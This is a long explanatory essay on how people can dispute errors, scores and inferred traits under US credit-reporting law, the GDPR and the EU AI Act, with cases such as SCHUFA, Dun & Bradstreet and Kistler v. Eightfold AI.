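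Data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal data, are the largest group whose coverage under the Fair Credit Reporting Act is disputed. They maintain that the act does not currently cover them, according to American Banker's *CFPB kills proposal to rein in data brokers*. In December 2024 the CFPB proposed a rule to clarify that many of them are consumer reporting agencies, which have duties on accuracy and privacy, as EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, explained. The bureau dropped the proposal five months later. In CFPB's *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), the acting director wrote that the proposal did not match the bureau's current interpretation of the act, which it was revising, and that commenters had questioned its authority to issue many of the provisions.

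The statute did not change, so a court can still find that a particular broker is a consumer reporting agency. But a person has to prove this before she can see her file, and she may need the file to know whether a lawsuit is worthwhile.

A person has a weaker right if she was refused credit because of information from a third party that isn't a consumer reporting agency. If she writes to the lender within 60 days, it must disclose the nature of the information. The lender might disclose only that it used "a record of a court judgment", without naming the court or identifying which Maria Garcia the judgment was against.

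### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) gives loan applicants a right to learn why they were refused, wherever the lender got its data. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses her, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

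The regulation's sample form lists "Collection action or judgment" as a standard reason, which would be a useful clue to a possible error for someone who has never been sued. But the official commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why that factor counted against her, and it discourages listing more than four reasons.

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders that base decisions on complex algorithms must still give reasons, even if they have difficulty understanding their own models. A second circular, which CFPB (2024) published in the Federal Register, concluded that lenders could not tick a reason on the sample form that did not accurately describe why they had refused someone.

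Both circulars were among dozens of documents that the bureau withdrew at once in May 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). This is how the federal position on disputes about records now looks:

| Subject | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons for refusing credit | ECOA and Regulation B | In force |
| Notice, access, dispute and reinvestigation | FCRA | In force |
| Reasons when a lender uses a complex model | Circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 | Withdrawn |
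| What counts as a reasonable investigation | Circular 2022-07 | Withdrawn |
| Matching people by name alone | Advisory opinion, 2021 | Withdrawn |
| File disclosure and background screening | Two advisory opinions, 2024 | Withdrawn |
| Algorithmic scores for hiring | Circular 2024-06 | Withdrawn |
| Logically impossible entries in files | Advisory opinion, 2022 | Not on the withdrawal list |
| Data brokers as consumer reporting agencies | Proposed rule, 2024 | Withdrawn before adoption |

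Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker* (2025) lists "Facially False Data", the 2022 opinion on impossible entries. The opinion covers mistakes such as an account that became overdue before it was opened, which a computer can catch without any other information about the person. It doesn't help Maria Garcia, because her wrong entry is plausible.

The bureau said it withdrew the documents because it wanted to issue guidance only where that reduced the burden on companies, was cutting back enforcement, and thought nobody had a strong claim to rely on nonbinding documents. It added that it might reissue some of them. An applicant has the same statutory rights as before and can still sue, but she has lost a federal document to quote to a lender, and the bureau announced that it would not prioritize enforcement against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance.

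The withdrawals appear to still be in effect. The *GUIDANCE Act of 2026* (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2026), a draft bill from May 2026, would cancel several of them. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a mortgage-industry column, reports that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" on AI models that same month, but its description closely resembles the withdrawn Circular 2022-03. No other source seems to confirm that a new circular exists, and the column may have the number wrong.

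Two other changes make these gaps harder to get around. Since July 21, 2026, Regulation B no longer recognizes the "effects test", under which a lending rule could be unlawful because of its unequal results, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). An applicant who showed that a matching method attached false records mainly to people with Hispanic surnames would now get less help from the regulation. The CFPB also now takes the view that the FCRA displaces most state laws on the subjects it regulates, as Foley's *CFPB Announces New Interpretive Rule Clarifying Scope of FCRA Preemption* explains. Courts may disagree, but a state that tries to strengthen dispute rights can expect a legal challenge.

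### The Eightfold lawsuit

The central question in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* is whether the FCRA covers hiring software. Erin Kistler, who has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied to PayPal for two senior product manager jobs in December 2025. The application pages had "eightfold.ai/careers" in their address. She did not get an interview. The other plaintiff, Sruti Bhaumik, has more than ten years of experience in project management.

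According to the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Eightfold's software compares the applicant's profile with the job description and calculates factors such as the overlap in skills, the fit between past and future job titles, and the resemblance to people who have done the job well. It then combines these into a Match Score, in half-point steps, using tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes. The plaintiffs say this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency and the score part of a consumer report. They say that nobody gave them the standalone disclosure, a copy of the report or a chance to correct it before rejecting them. They also sue under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, which allows for $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater.

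The plaintiffs don't identify a wrong entry. They make their allegations about what Eightfold collected on Kistler, such as social media profiles and location data, "upon information and belief", meaning they suspect it but have not seen it. They could hardly be more specific, because their complaint is that nobody showed them the reports.

Eightfold disputes both the facts and the law. It told the press that it does not "scrape social media and the like" (Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*). In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software that lets employers analyze, for their own use, information applicants have provided (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). In July it added that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports (MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply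 in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026)).

The plaintiffs rely heavily on the company's publications. Its marketing mentions data from "public sources like career sites, job boards, and resume databases", and the plaintiffs say its privacy policy names LinkedIn, Stack Overflow and GitHub as sources for candidate profiles. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can obtain profiles without scraping them, or train a model on public data without adding that data to any applicant's file.

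That distinction may matter a great deal. If the software only compares the résumé Kistler sent PayPal with PayPal's job description, it resembles a tool PayPal might have built itself, and Eightfold's argument is strong. If it adds facts about her from elsewhere, the result looks much more like the background reports Congress had in mind in 1970. Training on other people's careers falls between the two. In Circular 2024-06, the CFPB concluded that collecting worker data to train a scoring algorithm could count as "assembling or evaluating" information under the act, as could scoring people with data from other employers. The plaintiffs cite that circular, but the bureau withdrew it before they sued, so the court will have to interpret the statute without it.

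TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that legislators should settle the matter instead of courts stretching an old law. The objection has some force because the act's procedures assume that an employer decides on one person at a time. An employer that reads only the top 20 of 1,000 ranked applications never quite decides to reject the other 980, and it is unclear when it would owe them a copy of their reports. The plaintiffs treat a low ranking as an adverse action in itself. Under that reading, sending 980 automatic emails would cost the employer little, but answering the resulting disputes might be expensive.

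The case is now in federal court in Northern California. In *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, Mills (2026) described the case's main question as still open on October 1, 2026, and no ruling on the motion to dismiss appears to have been reported since.

If the plaintiffs win, an applicant could see a wrong job title and have it corrected. Disputing the score would be harder, because an agency does not have to include predictors in the file it discloses. The applicant might see the score in the copy of the report that the employer must separately provide, but a score of 2.5 would be as hard to disprove as a label such as "introvert".

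### European duties to tell people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly any organization that decides how to use personal data, whether or not it counts as a reporting agency. The regulation calls such an organization a controller.

Article 14 applies when a controller gets data about someone from a source other than that person. The controller must tell her who it is, what kinds of data it holds and why, who will receive them, and where they came from, including whether the source was public. It must do this within a reasonable period of at most one month, and no later than when it first passes the data on or uses them to contact her. Under such a rule, Kistler would not have had to guess about social media profiles.

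But the controller need not tell her what she already knows. It can also stay silent if telling her would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, if a law with suitable safeguards expressly provides for obtaining the data, or if professional secrecy forbids it. The exception for disproportionate effort matters most for scraped data, because a company that has copied millions of profiles can say it can't afford to write to everyone.

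Poland's data protection authority tested that argument in 2019 against Bisnode, a company that had collected details of more than six million people from public business registers. Bisnode emailed the roughly 90,000 people whose email addresses it had and put a notice on its website for the others, since it thought posting letters would cost too much. More than 12,000 of those emailed, roughly one in seven, objected to its use of their data. The millions of others had little reason to look for the website notice. The authority fined the company about €220,000, reasoning that it had postal addresses and could have used them. A Warsaw court later set the fine aside but upheld the duty to inform people who were still in business.

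The duty to inform people can bind governments too. In *Bara*, a 2015 case under the law that preceded the GDPR, the EU Court of Justice held that Romania's tax authority could not pass people's income data to the state health insurer without telling them.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person ask any controller whether it holds data about her and get a copy, along with any available information about its source. The controller normally has one month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex. It may withhold material to protect other people's rights, which can include trade secrets, and may refuse requests that are clearly unfounded or excessive.

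Article 16 of the GDPR gives a person the right to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed. While the controller checks a disputed entry, Article 18 lets her demand that it largely stop using the entry. US law has no general equivalent, so a lender there can keep refusing her credit during a 30-day reinvestigation of the entry. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people separate rights over some automated decisions.

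These rights have a practical weakness that the FCRA avoids. A US lender must name the agency that supplied the report when it refuses someone. A European who missed or never received an Article 14 notice has to think to ask and know whom to ask.

### Does a correction travel?

An error in one company's file is probably in others too. Suppose a supplier sold a false judgment against Maria Garcia to two screening companies, and one of them passed it to her landlord and her lender. She disputes it with that company and wins.

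| Who else has the error | Under the FCRA | Under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | The company must forward her dispute, and a supplier covered by the act must investigate | The company need not tell its supplier, but must tell her who it was if it knows |
| The landlord and the lender | The company must notify them only if she asks and names them, and only if they got the report in the past six months (two years for employers) | The company must notify them unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
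| The other screening company | A supplier that finds an error must report it to the nationwide agencies it supplies, which may not include this one | The supplier must notify it once the supplier has corrected its own record |

Article 19 of the GDPR makes the company, which knows where it sent the data, responsible for telling recipients about a correction. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice also ruled, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that a person is generally entitled to know who the recipients are, not just their broad categories. But the company doesn't have to tell the supplier it got the data from. If Garcia stopped after correcting the first company's file, the other company could go on reporting the judgment. She would have to find the supplier and dispute the record there, and the supplier would then have to tell both companies.

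Under US law, a dispute goes automatically to the source of the data, but the affected person has to contact the companies that received the data. That is a heavy burden for someone who has just lost an apartment, and the companies' refusals can stand even after she has contacted them.

If the supplier is a data broker that doesn't accept that the FCRA applies to it, perhaps nobody has a duty to pass anything on. As a partial substitute, California has since 2026 let residents use a single state website to tell all registered data brokers to delete their personal information. This saves a person from disputing an error with hundreds of companies, but it also removes correct records, and it doesn't apply to data that the FCRA already covers.

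Even a correction that reaches everyone may not last, because the supplier will run its matching software again on the next batch of court records. The judgment is still on the court's website, and it still names a Maria Garcia in the same city. The FCRA addresses part of this problem. An agency can put a deleted item back only if the supplier certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the agency must then tell her within five business days. But a company that stored only the deletion might not recognize the same judgment when it arrived from another supplier under a different reference number. The company would need to record that the judgment does not belong to this person and check each new match against that record. In Bee's case, too, the food card and the vehicle registration could both have been correct, and only the link between them needed changing.

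## Can a person dispute a prediction or an inferred trait?

An official could have found out with a visit whether Bismillah Bee's husband owned a car, but nobody can settle a prediction that way, because the event has not happened yet. In July 2018, a German woman whom the courts call OQ asked TeamBank for a loan of €5,000. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, sent the bank a score of 85.96 percent, an estimate of the chance that she would pay. TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused her. SCHUFA had no missed payments on file for her, and she had met her mortgage commitments, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

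OQ's good record does not refute the score. As the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) described the method in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. If 1,000 applicants share her score and the estimate is sound, about 860 will repay and 140 will not. Even if OQ repaid every loan she took out, the estimate would still be right, because she would be one of the 860. Because the bank refused her, nobody will learn whether she would have repaid this loan.

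The legal scholars Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove argue in *The Prediction Society* (2023) that rights to correct data suit statements about the past or present better than forecasts, which are neither true nor false when a company acts on them.

OQ might still be able to argue that a narrower group describes her better. Suppose SCHUFA's model ignores whether people have kept up a mortgage, as she has. Of the 1,000 applicants with her score, 140 default, but only 12 of those defaults are among the 400 applicants who have kept up a mortgage. The 14 percent default rate is correct for the whole group, but the rate for people with a mortgage like hers is 3 percent. Yaojun, the vegan patient with a blood disorder, could make this kind of argument because medical research had already described people like him. To make it, OQ would need SCHUFA's own data on the 400.

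### Which inferences can someone check?

Inferred attributes differ a great deal in how someone could prove them wrong, and so in which ground of challenge is worth trying.

| Inference | What would settle it | Ground that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| A pool in the garden | A photograph or a visit | The fact is wrong |
| Monthly income | Pay slips or a tax return | The fact is wrong |
| Ethnicity | Her own statement | The rule should not use it |
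| Living in poverty | A detailed household survey | The fact is wrong, if someone pays for the survey |
| Default within a year | Waiting, if she gets the loan | The inference is unsound for people like her |
| Trustworthiness | Nothing both sides would accept | The rule should not use it |

An applicant cannot check a prediction of default or a judgment of trustworthiness, but a lender can check its default predictions by comparing old scores with what borrowers later did. If 5 percent of a group defaulted when the model predicted 14 percent, the model overestimated that group's risk. Wildfire scores and the property risk scores that First Street publishes can also be tested by comparing them with what happened to thousands of houses, although one unburned house cannot disprove a score. No event shows that someone is trustworthy, so a company has to choose a substitute, such as a former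 manager's rating, and its software predicts that rating instead.

### Ethnicity from a surname and an address

US law generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their ethnicity, except for mortgages. Anyone who wants to know whether a car lender charges Black customers more therefore has to estimate who is Black. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, came from researchers at the RAND Corporation. It combines census figures on the ethnicity of people with each surname and on where people of each ethnicity live:

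P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) ÷ Σₖ P(*k* | *s*) × P(*g* | *k*)

Here *r* is an ethnicity, *s* a surname and *g* a neighborhood, and the sum runs over every ethnicity *k*. The formula assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated among people of the same ethnicity.

In an invented example with only two groups, 40 percent of the people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white. A woman with this name lives in a neighborhood that is home to 10 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. Her estimated probability of being Black is 0.4 × 10 ÷ (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1), or 87 percent. If she moves to a neighborhood where the two rates are reversed, the estimate drops to 6 percent.

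Baines and Courchane (2014), economists hired by a lenders' trade group, tested the method on mortgage applicants, who state their ethnicity. With a cutoff of 80 percent, the method identified only about a quarter of the Black applicants. Adding up the probabilities instead overestimated the number of Black applicants by 41 percent. A likely reason is that the census covers everyone in a neighborhood, while mortgage applicants are richer than average and more often white. The lenders had an interest in the result, because the CFPB was using such estimates against car lenders, but it is still a good reason not to use the method to label one person. The errors matter less when comparing average prices across thousands of loans, which is what the CFPB mainly wanted to do, though a biased count can still distort the comparison.

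A wrong label is easy to correct if someone asks the person it describes. When the car lender Ally agreed in 2013 to pay $80 million to minority borrowers it had allegedly overcharged, estimates of borrowers' ethnicity helped determine who would hear about the money, and many borrowers had to confirm their ethnicity to get it.

Correction is the wrong remedy if a lender uses estimates of ethnicity to set prices. A white woman misclassified as Black could prove the mistake and get the lower price, but the lender could still charge Black customers more. All of these customers could object that ethnicity should not affect the price, whether or not the estimate is right.

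### Poverty from satellites and phone records

In 2020, Togo's government wanted to send emergency cash to its poorest people but had no register of who they were. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how it found them. Models estimated the wealth of each area from satellite images, and the program chose the 100 poorest small administrative districts, called cantons. Another model then estimated how much each phone subscriber consumed per day. The researchers had trained it on survey answers from thousands of people, matched to records of how those people used their phones. Subscribers in the chosen cantons qualified if their estimate was below $1.25 a day.

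The program had enough money for about 29 percent of the people in those cantons. The phone model missed roughly 53 percent of the poorest 29 percent. Of every 1,000 people, 290 were meant to get help. Of those, 136 got it, and the other 154 payments went to people who were less poor. A lottery would have missed 206 of the 290.

The phone model wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer people than the geographic schemes the government was considering, such as paying everyone in certain places. It wrongly excluded 9 to 35 percent more people than methods that need a complete social register would have, but Togo had no such register.

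Poverty is a fact about the present, so a woman the program turned down could in principle prove that she is poor, but she probably has no pay slips or tax return. She can't usefully dispute the phone records, since she did make those calls, though the records may also include calls by relatives who borrow her phone. The model's weights would mean little to her. The practical remedy would be for someone to visit her and ask about her household's food, animals and spending, which the surveys used to build the model also covered.

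Visits and corrections would both cost money. If all 154 excluded people won an appeal, the program would need 53 percent more funds or would have to stop paying others. A program with a fixed budget could hold back some money for appeals. The first round would then reach fewer people, but the reserve would go to people whom a visitor had seen in person.

### Traits read from posts

A company can now ask a language model to infer someone's age, income or home town from what she has written. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including location, income, occupation and relationship status. The best model was GPT-4, which is much weaker than today's models. Its first guess was right in about 85 percent of cases, and one of its top three guesses was right in about 95 percent. In one example,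 a writer complained about waiting to make a "hook turn", a maneuver associated with Melbourne, and the model inferred the city. Removing explicit personal details with anonymization software did little to prevent such inferences.

In the test, people read the comments and labeled the attributes without knowing the facts of the users' lives, and the researchers scored the models against the labels those readers were fairly sure of. Like Betterview's tests of roof software, the test therefore measured agreement with a careful human looking at the same material. A user who lied about her age or joked about being broke could mislead both the model and the reader.

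If a model inferred each trait with 85 percent accuracy and its errors were independent, a profile of eight traits would be entirely correct only 27 percent of the time (0.85⁸). The person could easily correct most of those traits, such as her age and job, but only if the company tells her that it has guessed them.

A model can also act on a trait without any record of it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave language models the same kind of content in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched the speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, although nobody had mentioned race. In such a case, an applicant who asked to see the inferences about her would find no entry for race. To detect the pattern, someone would have to run the model on many matched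 texts.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a legal answer to these problems in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that European data protection law protects inferences less than other personal data. In a 2014 case about residence permits, the EU's Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an applicant's file was not personal data. The court took a broader view of personal data in its later *Nowak* ruling, but it still did not extend the right to rectification to an examiner's assessment.

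Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a person's reputation, and that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before using one, an organization would have to justify three things:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision
3. why the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

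The person could then challenge an inference she considered unreasonable. If she could check it, she would show that it was wrong. If not, she would give the organization more information to consider, as OQ might do with her mortgage.

The third requirement is the most useful to the homeowner told that a stain makes a leak likely, because the insurer would have to show how often stained roofs leak. The first would apply to a lender that used Reddit posts. Even with a very accurate model, the lender could fail to show that a joke about being broke is an acceptable basis for refusing a loan.

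Some scholars doubt that Europe needs a new right. Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2020 that the GDPR's accuracy principle already applies to opinions, so a person could challenge an assessment as inaccurate if it rested on too few facts or poor reasoning. Relying on that principle would be simpler than passing new legislation, but judges would have to work out what makes a prediction inaccurate. Companies can also object that justifying an inference exposes trade secrets, as Wachter and Mittelstadt expected.

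A reasonable inference can still be wrong about the person. SCHUFA could perhaps satisfy all three requirements with a table showing that 14 percent of people with OQ's score default. She could then use only the second stage of the proposal, where the organization would decide how much weight to give her additional information. The proposed right would therefore protect people better from bad models than from good models that are wrong in a particular case.

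German law had already adopted something like the third requirement. Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, as the CJEU quotes it, allows scoring only with data "demonstrably relevant" to the behavior being predicted, and only under a scientifically recognized statistical method. A score may not rest on address data alone. The Wiesbaden court that heard OQ's case doubted whether section 31 was compatible with the GDPR, because the section regulated how a score was used but not how it was produced.

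### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The CJEU reads this as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with her, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or she has given explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or her consent, she has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must provide the same rights.

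SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal which data it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It said that it made no decisions itself and that the banks decided on the loans. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who sided with SCHUFA. OQ then went to court.

In December 2023, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the applicant's score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ, the refused applicant, would have no way to get an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one, and the bank generally could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A homeowner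 whose insurer buys a roof rating from a supplier would face the same problem, as would a job applicant whose employer sees only a number from 0 to 5.

The ruling's weak point is that it depends on how the recipient uses the score. The same score counts as a decision if it guides a bank's refusal, but not if the bank only glances at it. *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring*, a paper from the German think tank cep, objected that credit bureaus cannot control on their own whether their business is lawful. The person scored has a similar problem, because she has to find out how a bank uses the score before she knows her rights.

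### What the company must explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit. It is unlikely that the stated weighting and the score both described the assessment that led to the refusal.

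An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman who was scored needed the data about her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges that earned the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account against other cases.

The CJEU gave her less than that, but more than the company had offered. She has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" that lets her understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

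That is a counterfactual explanation, and it has the weakness shown in Dana's case. The Court partly addressed this by pointing to a separate right under Article 15 to see the data and check its accuracy. A person should therefore ask for both the explanation and the data, since the data alone may not show which entries mattered.

If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally excluded access to trade secrets was incompatible with the GDPR. Letting an authority or court decide is sensible for predictions, because a judge with an expert could compare CK's score with other people's without publishing their scores. However, CK would have to take a dispute over a €10 phone contract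 to a judge.

### What national courts have done since

German courts disagreed about how a person proves that a score decided her case. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* collected the rulings before the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, took up the question:

| Court | What was enough, or missing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leipzig, 2024 | An abstract risk that scores decide | Court barred purely automated scoring of the claimant |
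| Bamberg, 2025 | Paid use of scores, and letters from banks | Same, plus €1,000 in damages |
| Bayreuth, 2025 | Loan refusals, which SCHUFA could not explain otherwise | €3,000 in damages |
| Munich and Nuremberg higher courts, 2025 | No specific proof that the score determined the refusal | Claimants lost |

The Munich and Nuremberg standard is very hard to meet, because the proof is in the bank's files. The Federal Court of Justice chose an easier standard on October 21, 2026, in four cases from Dresden. The claimant still has to show that a score was decisive. But if SCHUFA sent a company her score and the company refused her shortly afterwards, courts will presume that the score was decisive, according to Bergmann (2026) in *SCHUFA-Score*. She doesn't have to know how the company weighted it.

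The claimants nonetheless lost the orders they had won in Dresden, because the lower court had not properly examined whether an automated decision with serious effects had taken place. That court must now hear the cases again. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, concluded that the ruling raises the hurdles, while the lawyer Clemens Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, thought it made proof considerably easier. Pfitzer is right about people with a refusal letter dated a few days after a score, who have an easier case than before. Schebitz's conclusion fits someone who only sees that her score is poor and wants to improve it before she applies for an apartment, since she may have no right to an explanation. The lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) criticized the ruling in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts").

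One Dresden claimant's case shows why a person might want to ask earlier. SCHUFA had sent him a table of all the scores it had issued about him in a year. Pfitzer reports that the scores, all given to the same bank, put his chance of paying anywhere from 2.13 to 22.43 percent, and that SCHUFA's letter did not explain the differences. He couldn't tell whether they came from changes in his file, different scoring models or a mistake.

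Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered a related argument in June 2026. A company objected that an explanation had to concern a particular decision, and that it was not enough if its profile might have encouraged one "somehow, somewhere, sometime". In response, the court relied on the SCHUFA ruling, under which profiling is itself a decision when it decisively guides what a third party does.

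The Wiesbaden court ruled in OQ's case on November 19, 2025, more than seven years after the refusal. It found that SCHUFA's information was too general and ordered the Hessian commissioner to act against the company. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must tell OQ which of her data it used, why those data predict repayment, and whether her neighborhood affected the score. It must also rank the factors by influence, explain how changing them would alter the score, and say why 85.96 percent counted as high risk. The parties could appeal.

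SCHUFA may still keep secret its exact coefficients, the make-up of its comparison groups and their payment history. OQ would therefore learn, for example, that her mortgage counted for little, but she would not get the figures that could show whether people with such mortgages default less often. To make the argument about the group, she would have to persuade the authority or a court to examine those figures.

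Since March 2026, SCHUFA has offered a simpler score that adds up points for 12 published criteria. PwC Legal lists them, including the age of the oldest credit card, the number of recent credit inquiries and the person's own age. The old scores, which drew on more than 250 criteria, are to disappear by the end of 2028. People can recalculate their new score and spot a wrong entry. A recent immigrant who has always paid her bills will find that every entry is correct but that she gets few points for the length of her history. The published rules let her see what she objects to but give her no way to have it changed.

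Under EU consumer credit rules that began to apply on November 20, 2026, borrowers whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing can ask a person at the lender to explain the assessment, hear their view and review the decision. They don't have to prove that their credit score was decisive. But the lender may not know how the credit bureau calculated the score.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

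The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that covers more than credit. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organization that made a decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a system in one of the Act's high-risk categories, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on her that she believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights.

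Those categories include hiring, access to public benefits, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not home insurance. A European homeowner who lost her policy over a roof rating would have to rely on the GDPR.

Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, which is its main advantage over Article 22. An applicant could use it if a recruiter read her application with a low score beside it. However, it gives her a right only to an explanation, not to reconsideration, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide that right.

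It has become unclear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act takes effect. Article 86 had no start date of its own, so the Act's general date of August 2, 2026 applied. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records an amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that the amendment postponed the duties for the high-risk categories to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a job applicant could argue that her right already exists. An employer could reply that the rules defining a high-risk system do not apply yet, so there is no such system to explain. A court may have to choose between these readings, and the employer's would delay the right by 16 months.

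### Changing Article 22

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the rewrite would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

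The change would make it easier for a bank to let software refuse someone like OQ, though she would keep the right to contest the refusal. The dispute is therefore about whether the law should prevent such decisions or only let people challenge them afterwards.

Member states seem to prefer the existing text of Article 22. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a first compromise draft in the Council of the EU, where their governments negotiate, apparently dropped the changes to that article. The Council was still revising the wider package in May 2026, and no change to Article 22 appears to have become law.

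### Should some inferences be barred?

A right to contest leaves the misjudged person to challenge the inference herself, and some inferences can't be challenged successfully. She cannot disprove a label such as "untrustworthy". If a lender marks her down for her neighborhood, her address is correct, the prediction may be accurate on average, and a human reviewer who follows the lender's rules will confirm the decision. The argument for a ban is that the law should prohibit such inferences, or the use of the data behind them, for everyone instead of leaving each person to contest them.

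Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It also prohibits inferring employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, and sorting people by face or other biometric data to infer their race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. The last two bans apply only to biometric data, so they don't cover a model that infers such traits from someone's posts. The GDPR does restrict those inferences, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data indirectly revealing sexual orientation count as sensitive data.

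German lawmakers have considered a similar step for credit. A draft section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act would ban the use of address data in scoring, whereas existing law only bans scores based on addresses alone. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, criticized the ban. Lenders can reasonably say that addresses help them predict defaults, and that ignoring them would raise costs for some careful borrowers. But an address can move the estimate of a person's ethnicity from 6 to 87 percent, so using it can also let ethnicity affect a credit score. A ban may not prevent this, because shopping habits or phone records may reveal much the same thing, and someone would have to test the scores to find out.

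Banning the inference of a trait can do harm when the inference also has good uses. If nobody could estimate ethnicity, regulators would find it much harder to learn whether car lenders overcharge Black customers. If Togo had been unable to estimate poverty from phone records, more of its poorest people would have gone without aid. Barring particular uses, such as setting a person's price by her estimated ethnicity, makes more sense than barring the estimate itself. But it is hard to think of a decision about an individual that should rely on an estimate of a trait like trustworthiness, which no later event can confirm.

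Banning a use also makes it much simpler for a person to dispute a score. If scores are not allowed to include her address, she doesn't need SCHUFA's comparison groups or an expert on statistics. She can ask which of her data went into the score, as the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling allows, and check whether her address is on the list.

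## What makes a challenge procedure work?

If OQ found a forbidden address among the data behind her score, she would still need someone to hear her complaint and change the result. Legal scholars and designers have proposed several ways to arrange this. They disagree about how much to rely on the affected person, because she knows her own circumstances best but usually has little time, money or information about the system.

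### Hearings, human intervention and design

When a US government agency stops someone's benefits, constitutional due process generally entitles them to notice and some kind of hearing. Citron (2008) argued in *Technological Due Process* that software had weakened both protections, because the notices did not tell people enough to prepare a case and hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right.

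She also objected to the test courts use to decide how much procedure an agency owes. The test, from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits, weighs the value of preventing mistakes against the cost of extra procedure. Deciphering a program is expensive, but the expense is paid only once, while the benefit grows with every person the program has misjudged. If an expert charges $50,000 to find a fault that costs each affected family $2,000, no single hearing would justify the fee, but finding the fault would pay for itself once it had helped 25 families.

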